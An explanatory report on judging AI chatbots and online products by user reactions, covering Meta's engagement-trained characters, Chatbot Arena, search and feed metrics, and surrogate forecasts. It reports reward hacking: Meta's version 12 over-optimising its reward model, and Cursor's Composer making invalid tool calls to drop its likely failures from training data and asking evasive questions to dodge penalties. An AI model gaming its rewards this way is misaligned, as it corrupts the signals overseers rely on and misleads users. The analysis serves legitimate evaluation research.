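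The annotators' choices were inconsistent. Training the reward model on them raised its accuracy from 67% to 71% on pairs where three annotators agreed, but only from 59% to 60% when the label came from one annotator picked at random. A reward model trained on choices up to September 2024 correctly predicted only 50% to 51% of annotators' choices in later live chats, no better than chance. Still, most versions that Meta trained this way increased real users' engagement, so the annotators' choices must have captured something users responded to.

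### When and where users react

Nie and colleagues also built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, give a heart, give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment. They found four biases that made these models risky to train against.

Two of these problems concern when users give feedback. Users tended not to rate an early clarifying question, but to rate the concrete answer that followed. A chatbot rewarded for thumbs-up ratings would therefore learn to give long answers instead of asking what the person meant, even when the question was what made the good answer possible. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when phrases like "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, and this habit led to Meta AI's goodbyes.

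The other biases come from the conversation around the answer. The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between, say, romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict reactions fairly well from the type of chat alone. It can also predict them from the user's mood in earlier turns, since someone who has been enjoying the conversation may well approve of a dull answer.

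These last biases matter little when a developer compares several answers to the same message, because every answer gets the same advantage. The timing biases remain, because one answer may be a clarifying question and another a long reply. Meta eventually stopped using its predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, where the chatbot has more freedom to find whatever scores well. It used them only to help rank candidate answers when choosing training examples.

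A chatbot can also change which conversations people have. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which this makes the better of two models look worse. Users first ask each model for a routine email, and they accept 90% of the drafts from each. One model's drafts are usually excellent, so most of its users then ask for something harder, while most of the other model's users ask for another routine email. The better model succeeds on 70% of the hard requests and the other on 30%. But over the two rounds the better model averages 81% and the other 87%, because the better one receives far more hard requests. A model can also raise its average by steering people towards easy requests.

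This effect was probably small for hearts at Meta AI across the ten earlier versions. The reward model scored all ten on fixed prompts, and its scores closely matched the reactions of live users, who could ask whatever they liked.

### Version 12

Meta tested each new version of its characters for seven days against the current one. It measured engagement breadth, roughly the share of days on which the average user chatted, and engagement depth:

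depth = total activity ÷ number of users who were active at all

Depth is easy to misread on its own. If 40 people send 20 messages each and another ten send five each, the average is 17. If a new version drives away the ten light users, the average rises to 20, an 18% increase in depth even though total use has fallen. Breadth would also fall, so it helps to look at both.

Before a release, the team also used reward models to compare the new version's answers with the old version's. The table gives the new version's win rate according to two of these models, one based on users' conversations and one on internal conversations, followed by the live test results.

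| Version | Win rate, user conversations | Win rate, internal conversations | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

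Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight as improvements on both measures, but their figures support only six. Breadth fell slightly for version 8, though the drop could be due to chance.

Version 12 had the best win rate on user conversations, but on internal ones the reward model scored the previous version higher. In the live test, depth fell by 2.9% (95% interval roughly −5.6% to −0.2%). Breadth hardly changed, so an influx of light users probably doesn't explain the fall.

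The disagreement was informative because reward models trained on different conversations should make partly different mistakes, so a real improvement in a chatbot should raise its scores from both. If its score rises sharply on one and falls on the other, the chatbot may have learned what the first model scores highly rather than how to give better replies. Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had over-optimised in this way.

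It is less clear what the training had exploited. The researchers cite version 12 as one reason to stop using predicted user reactions as a direct reward, which suggests they had used the predictions that way. They also mention excessive emojis, but by their own figures, 16.7% of version 12's answers contained an emoji, compared with 20.2% of version 10's.

The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates, or an unusually high win rate, as a warning. It aims for a win rate of about 60% and tries to stay below 65%. The table supports the warning about gaps better than the one about high win rates. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded 65% on user conversations, and they had the largest gains in breadth. The researchers write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but version 14 did not. The gap was 27 points for version 12, which failed, 11 for version 14 and at most 6 for the others.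 With only one failure, though, many other rules would also fit the data.

The gap also can't reveal a fault that both reward models share. Both had learned what annotators found engaging, so both might have given high scores to a character that was engaging but bad for people.

### What a week of engagement can show

Because Meta assigned users at random, its tests are good evidence that most new versions made people chat more during the test week. For a character built to entertain, more chatting is also reasonable evidence that people enjoyed it. But they may have chatted more for other reasons. For example, version 10 introduced pictures that the chatbot sent unprompted, which Nie and colleagues call the main cause of that version's gain.

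Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people for longer. They adjusted the internal workings of Llama 3.1 70B, the model on which Meta had built its characters, to produce versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. In a randomised trial, 2,028 UK adults were assigned to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points.

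If the gap shrank steadily, it was still about 9.5 points after the first five sessions. A one-week test would have measured the novelty effect and missed most of the decline. Over the month, people never found the warm versions more helpful overall, and four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for their psychosocial health. Yet the warm versions made people more attached, sadder when conversations ended, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A company could therefore see people keep coming back even as they enjoyed the product less.

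The trial set how often people chatted, so it can't show how much they would have used each version by choice. It also compared a warm version with a cold one, which differ more than two successive Meta versions do.

Evidence over a year is weaker. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who remained more engaged with chatbots had slightly lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with other people in person. But the second survey measured engagement, time with others and well-being at the same time, so loneliness may have led people to the chatbots. Well over half of the original group had also dropped out. The study is a reason to measure well-being directly, but it isn't good evidence that more engagement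 lowers it.

### Training coding tools on users' reactions

Programmers often find out quickly whether an answer was good, because bad code tends to fail. Cursor, which makes the code editor used in METR's first trial, trains its coding model, Composer, directly on how users respond. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a process that can produce a new version every five hours. In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

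Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. It uses tools, for example to open files, and Cursor had been discarding every example with an invalid tool call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which removed its failures from the data and created selection bias. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Composer then started asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Meta's rewards discouraged questions instead, and neither system's rewards had much to do with whether the user needed to be asked.

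Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to sustain because they are trying to get work done. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher score must mean a better model. That is right, but such a reward is hard to design. Cursor noticed the evasive questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and the reward alone would have let edits keep falling.

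Microsoft takes a more cautious approach with the suggestions that GitHub Copilot offers as people type. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) explains that the reward is based on another AI model's judgement, while users' reactions help decide whether to release the result. In one A/B test, a new model's suggestions received about 3% more acceptances, a difference that could easily be chance. But users dismissed 12% more suggestions, and the amount of accepted text still in place after 30 seconds fell by 13%, problems that a team counting only acceptances would have missed.

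These signals also depend on how the editor shows suggestions. Preventing ignored suggestions from reappearing cut dismissals by 22% with no change to the model. Measuring how much text people keep can favor longer suggestions, which can raise the total even if people keep the same fraction of them.

During internal testing, the team found that an early version often wrote the right code a line or more away from where it belonged. Neither its prepared tests nor its experiments on users had caught this. The team collected such failures into a test of 19 cases, which it now runs on new candidates before any of its larger tests.

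## Chatbot Arena: ranking models by public vote

Meta's users reacted to one chatbot at a time, so a heart couldn't show whether another model would have given a better answer. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare two answers to the same request. The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, was later renamed LMArena and then Arena, and now belongs to a company.

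*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where visitors type any prompt and see answers from two models without knowing which models wrote them. They can continue the conversation before voting that the first is better, the second is better, the two are tied or both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. The founders chose comparisons over scores because so many different visitors would never all score answers by the same standard.

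### From votes to ratings

A simple count of wins would be unfair to models that face strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model a rating R and picks the ratings that best fit all the votes. The chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

This formula has the same form as the one for Meta's helpfulness scores, but it uses the Elo scale from chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one.

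Arena (2026) published a text ranking of 427 models on 22 November, based on 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and Gemini 4 Argon came second with 1,520. A 7-point lead means voters should prefer Carbon to Argon about 51% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which costs about a hundredth as much as Carbon, had 1,436 points, and voters should prefer Carbon to it only 63% of the time.

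### What blind comparison repairs

In a comparison, the voter's mood, standards and choice of question are the same for both answers. Hiding the models' names also removes the effect of reputation, and votes cast after the names appear don't count, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides the newest evidence in favour of comparisons. It analyses 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters saw often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

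Suppose two answers deserve 6 and 7 out of 10. A visitor who expects at least a 5 votes for the second, while one who expects at least an 8 rejects both, even if both visitors agree about which is better. A thumbs score would have made visitors' rising standards look like a decline in the models, and it could also have hidden progress. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, but visitors rejected both answers about equally often in the two months, 20.6% and 19.4% of the time.

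The researchers had labels for each prompt's difficulty but not the prompts themselves, so some of the harshness may reflect harder questions. But the harshness also increased on easy English prompts and among votes from the same internet address.

### Who votes, and can they check the answer?

Blind voting does not ensure that the voters are typical users. As of 22 November, Arena (2026) classed 3.1 million of its text votes, a third of the total, under software and IT. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites a sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. The mix of prompts also changes. The share in languages other than English grew from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, so a model that was good at Russian could have risen in the ranking without improving.

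One overall rating can also serve some users badly. In simulations based on Arena votes, *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) found that the top four or five models could fail to represent groups with different needs. Arena now publishes separate rankings for eight occupational fields and for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of all prompts.

Voters do best when they can test an answer. *BigCodeArena* (2025) let people run the code that two models had written before they voted. Two experienced programmers judged 470 of the comparisons and agreed with 80% and 86% of the original votes. The programmers agreed with each other 83% of the time, so the voters did about as well as one could expect. Answers based on web searches take more work to check. For these, *Search Arena* (2025) found 68% agreement between users and experts on 100 samples after excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected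 from guessing.

Surge AI, which sells human-rated data and so has an interest in the matter, disagreed with 52% of 500 Arena votes. In one case, the winning answer made up something Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*. The 52% is hard to compare with the other figures because voters can also declare a tie or reject both answers.

Voters who agree with experts on only 68% of pairs can still produce a sound ranking if their mistakes are random. Suppose experts would prefer model A to model B 70% of the time. A then wins 0.70 × 0.68 + 0.30 × 0.32 = 57% of the votes, so its lead is smaller but it still ranks first. Collecting more votes makes that result clearer, but it doesn't correct the ranking if the mistakes mostly favour answers that look impressive.

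### Adjusting for length and formatting

Arena tries to remove one such bias by adding the length and formatting of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = quality gap + β × style gap

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Suppose A gives longer answers than B and beats it 60% of the time, for log-odds of 0.405. If the extra length adds 0.300 to the log-odds, as estimated from votes across the site, the remaining 0.105 is the quality gap. With answers of equal length, A would win only about 53% of the time, and its rating lead would fall from 70 points to 18.

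The style adjustment can remove too much. If a model writes more when it knows more, β will include some of the credit for its knowledge. The adjustment can also miss flattery in short, plain answers. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company stopped adjusting its search ranking by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently in search.

In May 2026, Arena used the same method to correct two other biases. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into blind comparisons, which brought in votes from people who had come to use a chatbot. These voters tended to favour the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

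### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put the experimental version just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of GPT-4o, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But Meta had released a different version, and Interconnects' *Llama 4* reports that many people had noticed how differently it behaved from the experimental one.

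LMArena responded within days that Meta should have made clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and added the public version to the site. That version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro (Wiggers, *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*). In November 2026 it ranked 260th. Age alone doesn't explain the low rank, since 2024 versions of all three rivals still ranked higher.

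Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to start a company, later told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

The score of 1,417 may well have accurately measured how much Arena's visitors liked the experimental version, but it was misleading because Meta used it to promote a different model.

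### Choosing the best of many versions

Companies can enter unreleased models in Arena under code names and see the results privately. Arena publishes scores only for versions the company releases. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Several of the study's researchers work at Cohere, whose models Arena also ranks.

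Testing many versions inflates the best score even if all are equally good. Each rating is partly luck, because it depends on which visitors happened to vote. The standard error is the typical size of that luck, and the highest of 27 ratings will on average be about two standard errors too high. Any one version has only a 2% chance of scoring that far above its true rating, but there is a 46% chance that at least one of the 27 will.

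The table shows the expected excess for the best of several equally good versions, assuming they face opponents of similar strength with well-established ratings.

| Versions tested | Excess in standard errors | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

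In the November 2026 ranking, 13 extra points would have lifted the model in 11th place to fifth.

Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. LMArena was right, but this doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes only its best result benefits from that noise.

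The size of the benefit is also disputed. The paper's summary says that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, while its main text gives about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena objected that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions differed. It put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

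If the versions do differ, picking the best one also brings a real improvement that new votes would confirm. LMArena approves of this because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. But Arena can only identify the version its visitors like best, and a more popular version can be less helpful, as Meta found when it trained a chatbot to get more hearts.

### What the vote data are worth

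Companies also learn from the prompts that visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. LMArena complained that the paper put the share of open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for those with downloadable weights, a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

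Having last month's prompts helps because some of them recur. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. To test how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, using Arena conversations for 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge.

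| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers concluded that the gains were specific to Arena. That is plausible, but the model may have become better at conversation in ways that MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, doesn't measure.

LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment did not show a gain on Arena itself. ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings, but that might not hold for a model trained on Arena's data. Under the rating formula, the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% would correspond to a gain of about 200 points, and nobody has shown a gain of that size in live votes.

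### What Arena changed

LMArena first replied to the paper that it published scores only for released models, so companies could not simply report their highest score. Willison objected that a company could still test dozens of versions and release the one that scored best. LMArena also said that any developer could test several versions, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. But a laboratory that can afford to train only one version gains little from being allowed to enter 27.

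The table compares the paper's five recommendations with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated in April 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Private results go only to the developer |
| Limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, subject to capacity |
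| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Show models in a way that reduces uncertainty fastest | Mostly equal chances, with more contests for new and leading models |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

Since September 2025, Arena has also marked the scores of models tested privately before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The policy doesn't specify whether the earlier votes still count after that. If Arena adds 3,000 new votes to the 3,000 that helped a company choose among 27 versions, the expected excess falls from 13 points to about 6. If it counts only the new votes, the excess disappears. Arena did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated several of Claude Fable 5's scores using only votes from that month onwards.

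The rules now also address the Maverick problem. A developer that wants a score before a model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested version is the one it will release. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that rankings of this type can also be deliberately manipulated, and proposed defences.

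### Arena in late 2026

Arena is free to use and makes money by selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI laboratory uses the ranking and that the paid service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

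Some of Arena's customers are the companies it ranks, although it presents itself as a neutral third party. This is a conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that anyone has bought a better score. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, so outsiders can check some of the calculations, but not how many private versions a company tested before it released one.

The company has also begun to measure more than preferences. In June 2026 it launched a ranking of AI agents, which carry out longer tasks. The ranking is based partly on what users do, such as downloading a file or asking the agent to try again. In October it added the Alignment Index, which covers failures such as taking unauthorised actions or falsely reporting that a task is finished. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first version of that index, but none was among the top 15 in November's text ranking.

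Behavioural measures can also have selection problems. Arena's score for how well an agent responds to correction originally counted only the turns after a user pointed out a mistake, so an agent that made many mistakes had many chances to score, while one that got everything right the first time earned no credit. In September 2026, Arena changed the method to include every turn it could judge.

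## Search engines and social feeds: finding a measure of long-term success

Arena's original method gave credit to agents whose mistakes users had to point out. Microsoft's Bing search engine had a similar problem more than a decade earlier, when a fault in an A/B test gave some users very poor search results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that these users each made over 10% more distinct queries and brought in over 30% more revenue.

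When search results are bad, people tend to search again and to click on more advertisements, which look more relevant by comparison. The gains in queries and revenue would probably have disappeared as users moved to a rival, but the test was too short to show that. Microsoft's executives had set Bing two main goals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. A team that judged each test by queries and revenue would have had a reason to make the search engine worse.

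### Why Bing counted sessions

Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries in a month into three parts:

distinct queries = users × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity.

An A/B test can't show whether a version attracts more users, because the experimenters decide how many people see each version. Queries per session are hard to interpret, because a fall may mean that people found what they wanted sooner or that they gave up. The team therefore preferred sessions per user, assuming that satisfied people come back with new questions. It would rather have counted tasks than sessions, but had no good way to tell where one task ended and the next began.

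The total number of queries can rise even as users lose trust in a search engine. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten sessions a month with two queries per session, for 20,000 queries in all. If worse results raise the queries per session to 2.3 and cut each person's sessions to 9.6, the total rises about 10% to 22,080, although people come back 4% less often.

Something like this happened when Bing later made its results worse on purpose. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which users put more effort into refining their queries, gradually lost confidence and came back less often. That supports using sessions per user as a measure, but it also shows that the measure can take time to change.

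Sessions per user also barely change in most tests. *Seven rules of thumb for web site experimenters* reports that the changes in Bing's experiments had a standard deviation of about 0.25%, so a rise of 2% would more likely be an error than a real improvement. The number of users a test needs grows with the inverse square of the effect. If two measures vary equally from person to person, detecting a change of 0.25% takes 1,600 times as many users as detecting one of 10%. Running the test for longer doesn't always help, because the margin of error for several of Bing's key measures did not shrink over time. Teams therefore have a strong incentive to return to measures that change quickly, such as clicks.

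### What Twitter's users said they wanted

People may also return to a product for things they would rather not see. In 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or staying on it for at least two minutes. In the company's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a feed that showed the newest posts first.

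In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 American users about both feeds. They collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown each person and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants judged all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them. The table gives the effect of the engagement ranking compared with the newest-first feed, in standard deviations.

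| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wish to see similar tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets that the engagement ranking selected were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. They left readers with a slightly worse opinion of their political opponents. Overall, people were almost as happy with the newest-first feed, even though the engagement ranking would have looked clearly better if judged by time spent on the site.

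Each participant judged both feeds, so differences between people can't explain the results. But the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and the study measured reactions to single tweets at one moment. Milli and colleagues point out that experiments lasting up to three months on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of the feed algorithm on hostility between political camps. The audit is therefore better evidence of what people want to see than of how a feed affects them.

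The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but mostly because it left out tweets from the reader's opponents. Attacks on those opponents were about as common as in the engagement feed. When a reader wanted to see two tweets equally, choosing the less hostile one greatly reduced hostility without removing more of the other side's views. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so it's hard to know how either version would work in practice.

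Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values expressed in the X feeds of 715 American users with the values those users said they held (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*). They trace the mismatch to conflicts in what people engage with, which suggests that better predictions of engagement wouldn't remove it.

According to Milli and colleagues, experts from seven platforms agreed at a workshop that using users' survey answers to rank posts can improve retention. To learn whether it does so on a particular site, a company has to wait to see whether users return.

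### What users learn over several months

Google has run long experiments on the number and quality of ads in its search results. Showing more ads raises revenue at first, but people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them. Google calls this ads blindness, and it calls the opposite change ads sightedness. If a page carries 10% more ads and people become 12% less likely to click on each one, total clicks fall by about 3%.

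To measure this, Google had to separate what users had learned from the immediate effect of the extra advertisements, which also varies with the season and other updates. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that the simplest solution was to end the test by showing both groups the same pages. Any difference in clicking must then come from what the groups had seen before. But this method gives a result only after months of testing.

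Their other design gives results while the experiment is still running. One group sees the extra advertisements every day for about three months. Each day, Google also shows them to a newly chosen group whose members have otherwise almost always seen the normal pages. Both groups see the extra advertisements that day, but only the first is used to them, so the difference in their clicking measures how much people have learned so far.

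Across ten changes to the advertising system, the learning followed a simple curve:

learned effect after t days = L × (1 − e^(−kt))

L is the eventual effect and k is the speed of learning. Participants at the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues said that changes to a social feed take about a month to have half their eventual effect on the number of daily users. If that effect follows this formula, a one-week test captures only 15% of it and a two-week test 28%.

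Google used what it learned to halve the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages over two years, and reports that this benefited both users and the business. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found in *Focus on the Long-Term* that people's willingness to click depended on the quality of the advertisements they had seen or clicked before, including the pages behind the links. This makes it less likely that the results came from a technical flaw. Google recognised users by cookies, small files that many people delete, but lost cookies wouldn't explain why better advertisements made people more willing to click.

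Companies can usually tell whether a change helps or harms without running a three-month experiment. Researchers at Netflix compared the results of 200 tests after two weeks and after two months, and the decision would have been the same in 95% of them. Sigerson and colleagues also collected exceptions, including these three.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
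| Facebook switched off some quality rules, including one against clickbait | About 0.4% more posts viewed after a month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher after three months |

In all three cases, the early figures favoured the version with lower quality. Such reversals are probably rarer than the published examples suggest, because people like to write about them. But a company that wants to improve quality could easily abandon a good change if it looks only at the first few weeks of data.

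### Forecasting an outcome that arrives late

When a company can't wait, it can try to predict the late outcome from several early measurements. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out the usual method. It needs old data that contain both the early measurements and the late outcome, and a new experiment that contains only the early measurements. The old data supply a forecast for each kind of user:

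index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Y is the late outcome, S stands for the early measurements, and X for what the company knew about the user beforehand. E[ ] means the average among such users in the old data. The company calculates this forecast for everyone in the new experiment and compares the two groups:

estimated effect = average index with the new version − average index with the old version

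Take an assistant whose makers want to know how many people will still use it after six months. In the old data, 60% of those with many sessions in their first week stayed, compared with 20% of the others. In a new A/B test, 30% of people have many sessions with the old version and 40% with the new one. The forecasts are

old version: 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32%

new version: 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36%

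so the company expects the new version to raise retention by 4 percentage points.

Even with random assignment, the forecast depends on two assumptions. One, called surrogacy, is that the new version affects retention only through first-week sessions. It fails if the new version gives more wrong answers and the extra sessions come from people returning to get mistakes corrected. If only 10% of those people stay, the true figure for the new version is

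0.3 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 31%

The company would have forecast a gain of 4 points from a change that cost it 1.

The other assumption, comparability, is that the relation in the old data still holds. If a rival product has appeared since then, for example, only 40% of people with many sessions might now stay, whichever version they use. Retention would then rise from 26% to 28%, half the forecast gain.

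The two sets of data can't show whether the assumptions are true, because neither contains both the new version and the late outcome. Using more early measurements can make surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertisement that gets people to click without interesting them in the product. If clicks on honest advertisements used to lead to purchases, a forecast of purchases based on clicks alone will be too high, but including the time people spend on the seller's site should help to correct it. The company could also record how often users corrected the assistant. If the old data included enough people who came back mainly to complain, the company could then see that few of them stayed.

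Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme for welfare recipients in California, where a randomised trial in Riverside had followed people for nine years. The programme raised the average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the late results from Riverside and tried to predict them from the early ones, using data from three other places to learn how early and late results were related. The table compares their forecasts with the average gain in employment over the early period.

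| Quarters of data | Average gain so far | Forecast from the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The early gains were large but faded, so the average gain over the first 18 months was almost double the true long-term effect. The index allowed for the fading, and its forecast after six quarters was very close. But its forecast after one quarter was badly wrong, with a 95% interval of only about 0.5 to 1.7 points. The interval accounts for uncertainty from chance but not for possible flaws in the method.

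The researchers could tell that six quarters were enough because they already knew the long-term result. Someone running a new programme wouldn't know when to stop measuring. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of completed studies that records which early measurements were sufficient for which outcomes. Such a library would be useful for AI assistants too, though the products change so quickly that a result from two years ago may no longer hold.

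The method has also worked for a business. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers chose which customers to target and later compared their forecasts with actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the effect estimated from the index was indistinguishable from the real one. Choosing customers directly by their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy.

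However, a simpler forecast is often good enough. Many workshop participants said it was hard to beat using an early measurement of the outcome, such as first-month use, to predict its later value. They mostly judged forecasts by whether they led to the right decision, which is easier than getting the size of an effect right. By that standard, the average gain so far would have passed the job training test, since it was always positive.

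### Learning from past experiments

Old data can mislead because people who use a product heavily differ from those who don't. Someone with plenty of free time will probably have more sessions in the first week and be more likely to stay for six months. Persuading a busy person to open the app more often won't give them more free time, so it may not make them stay. The links Meta found between hearts and retention have the same weakness. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden causes like this can make forecasts too high, and that early engagement can rise while retention falls.

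Statistical adjustment doesn't reliably solve the problem. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the internet radio service Pandora, researchers compared the true effects with estimates from ordinary user data. Even after detailed adjustments, the estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for cases with hidden causes, but it requires its own assumptions.

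Sigerson and colleagues recommend learning from past experiments where possible. If versions that raised first-week sessions by 1% usually raised six-month retention by 0.3%, a company can apply that ratio to its next test. Random assignment removes the problem of free time, since both groups should contain about the same number of busy people.

But chance can create a misleading correlation even here. Suppose a company runs 100 tests in which both groups get the same product. In some tests, the second group will happen to contain more enthusiasts, who have more sessions in the first week and stay longer, and in others it will contain fewer. A chart of the 100 results would show that higher early use goes with higher retention, even though the two groups in each test used the same product.

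One remedy is to split the users in every past test at random into two halves, then measure the effect on early use in one half and the effect on retention in the other. A chance cluster of enthusiasts in one half doesn't affect the results in the other, so only real effects should correlate across the tests.

Few companies have enough long experiments to do this well, because they need at least as many as there are early measurements in the forecast. Teams also usually stop a test early if the new version is obviously bad, so the past tests contain little evidence about harmful changes, which companies most need to recognise. Medical researchers face a similar task when they replace survival with an earlier sign, such as tumour size. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) argues for checking a replacement across past trials before relying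 on it, and extends the checks to indices that combine many measurements.

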